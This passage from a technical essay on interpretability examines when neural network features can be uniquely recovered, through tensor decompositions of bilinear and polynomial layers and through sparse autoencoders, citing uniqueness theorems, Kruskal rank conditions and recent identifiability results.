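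| Arrangement | Directions | Dimensions | Lowest power, one output | Lowest power, independent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | none | none |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Opposite directions can never be separated this way, because (−u·x)^k equals (u·x)^k up to sign, so the two terms merge. A layer of squares determines only the tetrahedron. It can't determine any three directions in a common plane, however many dimensions the layer has. A homogeneous quadratic in two variables has three coefficients, so we can rewrite three squares in the plane as combinations of any other three.

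It is unclear whether features in language models form such patterns. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, the arrangement in toy models depends on the training objective and on which features tend to occur together. A quadratic objective can favour one large block of shared dimensions over small polygons, and correlated features can form clusters or rings.

### The hidden units are already a decomposition

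The tensor theorems start from a tensor whose components are unknown. But a layer's weights already give a decomposition into H terms, one for each hidden unit. If this decomposition is unique, every exact decomposition into H terms of the same form consists of the hidden units. In that case, by the splitting argument, no decomposition has fewer terms, and longer ones are never unique.

Exact uniqueness therefore reveals the features only when they are the hidden units. Elhage and colleagues note that neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to clean features. If the same is true of the hidden units in a bilinear layer, a uniqueness theorem rules out any better set of H or fewer terms. A unique component also need not be meaningful to people, since it can be a hidden unit that responds to a mixture of unrelated properties.

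Liu's theorem has the same limitation when applied to a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, where the directions it recovers are the hidden units' input weight vectors. The theorem is more informative when the weights are secret and one can only query the network, as when copying a model through its public interface, a setting Liu mentions.

If a layer has more units than are needed to compute its function, its weights are one of many decompositions of the same length, and a shorter one might be unique and consist of the features. Training is unlikely to make units exactly redundant, but it may make them approximately so.

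### Grouping terms that share a factor

When a feature takes part in several interactions, one can combine all the terms that share its factor. In the negation example, this gives a single term made up of e_1 and the matrix o_1e_2ᵀ + o_2e_3ᵀ. The other ways of factorising this matrix no longer matter because the matrix counts as one object. The result identifies the negation feature and the plane containing its two partners, but not the partners themselves.

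The matrix–vector theorem of Koiran and Oliveira can guarantee that this coarser decomposition is unique, but its conditions limit the total rank of the matrices to n, so it allows at most 512 interactions when n = 512. Features in superposition would need the overcomplete version of the theorem, which is still missing.

Proving a theorem for bilinear layers would involve two further difficulties. The layer's function determines only the symmetric part of the tensor. In that part, e_1 appears in the second position of some terms and the third position of others, but the matrix–vector theorem groups terms by a single position. The groups can also overlap. If praise interacts with a feature besides negation, the term for "not good" belongs to both the negation group and the praise group.

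### Higher degrees from stacked layers

Patterns such as the pentagon need high powers, and stacking polynomial layers gives a high degree. Four layers of squares, for example, compute polynomials of degree 16. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) covers whole transformers built from polynomial layers, which alternate bilinear layers with a form of attention that is a polynomial of degree 5 in its input. It reports that these models perform comparably to standard transformers on language tasks.

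A higher degree does not make the hidden units of an individual layer unique. Usevich and colleagues point out that if two successive layers are not identifiable, neither is the full network. For example, suppose the first layer squares three features in a common plane. We can replace its units with three other squares and adjust the next set of weights so that the later layers receive exactly the same inputs and the network computes the same function.

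The features may nevertheless be unique components of the whole network's tensor. If the second layer squares each of these three results separately, the function is

y = o_1(u_1·x)⁴ + o_2(u_2·x)⁴ + o_3(u_3·x)⁴.

When the output vectors are independent, the directions u_1, u_2 and u_3 are unique for third and higher powers. This function therefore determines them, even though the first layer's hidden units could be different. Decomposing the whole function can thus reveal features that are not hidden units.

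This requires the function to be a short sum of such powers, which is a strong condition. For example, if a unit in the second layer squares the sum of two features' squares, the result contains the cross term 2(u_1·x)²(u_2·x)², which is not a power of one linear function. A useful theorem would have to allow such terms and, for transformers, also cover attention and skip connections.

### Approximate decompositions with fewer terms

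A layer's tensor might be close to a sum of r feature terms, with r smaller than H, and the remaining error might be noise from training. We can treat these terms as the layer's features only if we know that no other set of r terms fits about equally well.

Suppose the decomposition into hidden units is robust, meaning that any H terms whose sum is within δ of the tensor must be close to the hidden units. Then a fit with fewer than H terms must have an error above δ, since otherwise splitting one of its terms would give H terms that are within δ of the tensor but not close to the hidden units. The shorter fit is unique only if its own components are robust to errors of that size. They may be, because a decomposition with fewer terms can be better conditioned than one with more. But for tensors of order three, the guarantees that allow for errors and cover many times n components assume random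 components, and the components of a trained layer need not resemble random ones.

There is some evidence that training can bring a layer closer to a short decomposition. When Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the images while training their digit classifiers, fewer eigenvalues were large and the leading eigenvectors looked more like digits. But they computed the eigenvectors separately for each output direction, so the experiment does not show that a short CP decomposition of the whole tensor would be unique.

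Nobody seems to have published a direct test of uniqueness on trained weights. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works that use tensors to interpret language models, and describes interpretability as one of the least developed uses of tensor methods. A simple test would be to fit r terms to a trained layer's tensor from many random starting points and compare the components. If fits with equally small errors had different components, the features would not be identifiable at that error. Agreement between the fits would suggest uniqueness but not prove it.

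### Data and sparsity

Most current methods look for features in a network's activations rather than its weights, and use sparsity to make the features identifiable. Suppose at most m features are active on any input. If two different sets of feature values gave the same activation vector, their difference would give a linear relation among at most 2m feature directions. No such relation exists if the directions have a Kruskal rank of at least 2m. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the same condition in terms of the spark, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of directions, which must exceed 2m.

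For generic directions with n = 512, this allows up to 256 features to be active at a time, however many there are in total. The pentagon has a Kruskal rank of 2, so it allows only one. If too many features are active, different feature values can give the same activation. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart add up to zero, so if all three features have the same value, the activation is the same as if none were active.

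This argument assumes we already know the directions. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of sparse autoencoders, learning them from activations also depends on how the feature values arise. If two features always have the same value, for instance, the data contain only the sum of their directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstructing the activations can't reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions.

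Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, study whether separate training runs of a sparse autoencoder find the same features. They prove that agreement on the directions is not enough. For some sets of directions, two autoencoders can share all their directions and reconstruct the activations equally well, but disagree about which features are active. They identify four conditions under which the results should nearly agree:

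- the reconstruction error is small;
- the training data cover the activations densely enough;
- features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions;
- features occur in many different combinations.

The third condition is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property, which requires every sparse combination of directions to have nearly the same length as its vector of feature values. Nelson and colleagues require this only for combinations that occur in the data, so one can measure it on a trained autoencoder. They obtained more stable features and lower reconstruction errors with modified autoencoders. Their definition of identifiability concerns agreement between runs, but runs could agree on directions that the network itself doesn't use.

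Good scores on the usual tests don't establish that an autoencoder has found the true features either. The survey by Shi and colleagues cites an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. It also cites a theoretical analysis in which even the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

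Sparsity might also help choose between decompositions of a layer's weights. If we split a term into two parallel copies, both are active on the same inputs, so two active features replace one. A preference for few active features would therefore rule out this kind of splitting among decompositions with more than H terms. This could let us identify more features than hidden units, but only with a theorem that also excludes all other alternatives. Such a theorem would have to combine assumptions about the data and the weights, and nobody seems to have proved one yet.
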